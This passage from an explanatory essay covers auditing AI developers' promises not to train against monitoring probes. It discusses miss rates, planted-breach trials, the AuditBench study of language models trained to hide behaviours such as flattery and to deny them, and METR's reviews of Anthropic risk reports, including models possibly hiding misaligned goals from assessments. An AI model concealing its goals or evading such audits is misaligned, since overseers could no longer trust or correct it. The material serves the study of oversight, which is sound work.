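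That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer in breach has a method that defeats all the tests at once, and the 30% miss rate applies only when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of n clean results, still ignoring false alarms, is then

L = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ).

One test gives a ratio of 2.3, two give 3.7, three give 4.5 and five give 4.95. However many tests she runs, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.2, or 5, so the probability of compliance can't rise from 80% to more than about 95%. After the third test, she would gain more by replacing one with a different kind of test that the shared method might not defeat than by adding another of the same kind. If that halved the 20% to 10%, the limit on the ratio would double to 10.

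How large this shared risk is depends on transfer, which small experiments like that of Wehner and Fritz can't settle.

A long run of clean results can become weaker evidence as it grows. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in *Too good to be true*, using the example of a police line-up. In their model, each witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But there is a 1% chance that the police have run the line-up badly, for instance by making the suspect conspicuous, in which case each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

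If a suspect in a line-up is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, three witnesses who all pick him raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. Further witnesses who agree lower it, because agreement among so many people is more likely in a biased line-up than in a fair one. Gunn and colleagues found that no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three.

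False alarms can have the same effect on an audit. Suppose each test has an independent 5% false alarm rate, and the method that defeats all the tests also prevents false alarms. A compliant model passes all 20 tests only 36% of the time, while a developer using the method always passes. The likelihood ratio in favor of compliance, given a perfect record, peaks at about 3.9 with four tests and falls to 1.8 with twenty. From the 32nd test on, a perfect record is evidence of a breach. An auditor who runs dozens of tests should therefore expect a compliant model to fail occasionally, and should decide in advance how many failures she will accept.

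### Measuring a miss rate with planted breaches

All the miss rates above are invented, and an auditor needs measured ones. She can get them from models in which researchers have planted a breach:

1. The researchers make several copies of a starting model and train them in the same way, except that some of the runs contain a breach. In one batch, a probe's score might reach the reward in 2% of attempts. In another, the researchers might train ten versions and keep the one that looks best to the probe.
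2. A separate team runs the forensic test on every model, with thresholds fixed beforehand. The team doesn't know which models contain a breach or how many do.
3. The share of breaching models that pass is an estimate of the miss rate for that batch. The share of compliant models that fail is an estimate of the false alarm rate.

A small batch of planted breaches gives only a very rough estimate of how often the test misses one. If it misses 6 of 20, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 54%. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 8. If it misses 30 of 100, the interval narrows to between 21% and 40%, and the ratio to between 2.4 and 4.5. Since nobody will train a frontier model 100 times for this, researchers would have to use smaller models or short fine-tuning runs and hope that the results carry over.

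Even a precise detection rate applies only to breaches like those the researchers planted. A test might catch nine in ten leaks that affect 10% of attempts and almost none that affect 0.1%, so the average depends on the mix of leaks the researchers chose. Deliberate breaches are the hardest to imitate, because a dishonest company can keep training its model until it passes the test.

METR raised a related objection to the planted-model trials that Anthropic cited in its 2025 risk report. Human and AI auditors had identified hidden behaviours in those trials. METR found this unsurprising, because the behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, and the auditors could do especially well with access to the training data. It thought the trials gave little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated misalignment.

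### How training changes what auditors find

How hard a hidden behaviour is to detect can also depend on how researchers train it into the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) varied the training method systematically. It tests whether an investigator can identify a model's hidden behaviour, not whether a developer broke a promise about probes, so its figures can't serve as miss rates for a forensic test. But they do show how much a detection rate can vary.

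The researchers made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They installed each behaviour in some models with example conversations that displayed it, and in others with invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess. For half of them they used only examples of good concealment, and for the other half they also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

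An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Its average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and from good concealment only, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and from both kinds of example.

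If a forensic test had the corresponding miss rates of 49% and 78%, and a false alarm rate of 5%, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of about 2 for the first group and 1.2 for the second. If the probability of compliance was 80% before the test, a clean result would raise it to 89% for the first group and only 83% for the second.

The choice of training also affected which tools helped. On the easiest models, the investigator succeeded 86.6% of the time with the best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue. On the hardest, no tool raised the investigator's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. Tools that read or altered the target's activations, which are the closest to probes, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by 3.8 points on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues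 warn that a benchmark with a single training set-up can create "false confidence" in tools that fail on harder targets.

Results also varied with how the investigator used a tool. When the investigator had to write its own openings for text completion, it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It succeeded in about 15% of runs on behaviours that the assisted version reliably revealed in the document-trained models. An auditor should therefore measure the miss rate of her whole procedure, including the people or agents who will carry it out.

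AuditBench has no measured false alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator knows there is something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour develops more diffusely. Most of the results come from a single base model. A similar benchmark for the no-training promise would need to include compliant models, especially ones whose ordinary training had shifted the activations the old probe reads.

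### What an auditor can write

Accountants word their conclusions to fit the evidence behind them. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a guide from Kenya's accountancy institute to a standard for checking sustainability reports, explains that a "limited assurance" engagement involves fewer procedures and ends in a negative form of conclusion. The auditor reports that she found no sign of a problem, not that there is none. A clean forensic result supports this kind of conclusion. The table lists sentences an auditor of the no-training promise might write, from weakest to strongest, with the evidence she would need for each.

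| Sentence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "We ran these tests on the model that the developer gave us and found no sign of a breach." | A record of the tests, with thresholds fixed beforehand |
| "The same tests caught 70% of the accidental leaks that researchers planted in similar models." | Blind trials that measured both error rates |
| "We now think an accidental leak of that kind about a third as likely as before." | The same trials, a stated starting probability for each kind of breach, and reason to think that the leaks resemble real ones |
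| "In the records we examined, no monitor's output reached the rewards, the training data or the choice of version." | Reward code, data records, decisions about versions, and interviews with staff |
| "The developer kept its promise for this model." | Proof that the records are complete and that there was no hidden training, from checks that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor |

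An auditor can support the first three sentences mainly with a forensic test, though she would also need evidence that the model she tested is the one the company uses. To support the last two, she would need access to the training process.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance that pair conclusions with evidence in a similar way. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and take most of the company's statements at face value, so they can't detect intentional concealment. At the second, they work for months with internal documents, samples of training logs and staff interviews. They can then detect negligence and cherry-picked results, but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. An audit at this level could support the fourth sentence in the table, as long as the auditor says which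 records she examined.

The third level adds full access to models and continuous oversight of major training runs over several years, which would expose most concealment. Only the fourth is designed to detect deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs. That matters for the fifth sentence, because a developer could train against a probe in a short fine-tuning run. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the fourth level was infeasible but might be ready in late 2027 if investment began soon. They loosely estimated that the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement and the top two would cost several million dollars a year.

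METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report has good examples of sentences that match their evidence. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the model had received no negative reward directly for reasoning in its chain of thought about things like deception or cheating. This comes close to a promise not to train against probes, but it concerns written reasoning, not activation probes.

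METR could not publish the answers, but to check them it arranged to question employees who had not seen what the company wrote. It reported that it had interviewed only one by publication, and that it "did not notice substantial inconsistencies" between the answers and what this employee believed. This disclosure lets readers see how little evidence supports the finding. METR also said that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

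In one of its checklist answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An auditor who had repeated the first answer as a finding would have had to withdraw it, even though nobody had tried to mislead her.

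In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers agreed that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. But they marked themselves "Uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. Other testing had found milder misbehaviour that the assessment missed, and the model might have recognized some of the scenarios as artificial. METR recommended that Anthropic set aside some assessment techniques and never optimize against them.

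The review also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. This matters because a company that can block one review and commission another can choose among auditors as it can among versions of a model. The terms changed in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to that of its own employees, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

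The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. None of these categories obviously covers reward code or monitor outputs, so the researchers might be able to gather evidence for the fourth sentence in the table. Redactions could still limit how precisely they state their findings. In a separate study, METR concluded that the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models had roughly doubled in a year, but Anthropic's redactions restricted how METR could communicate more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.
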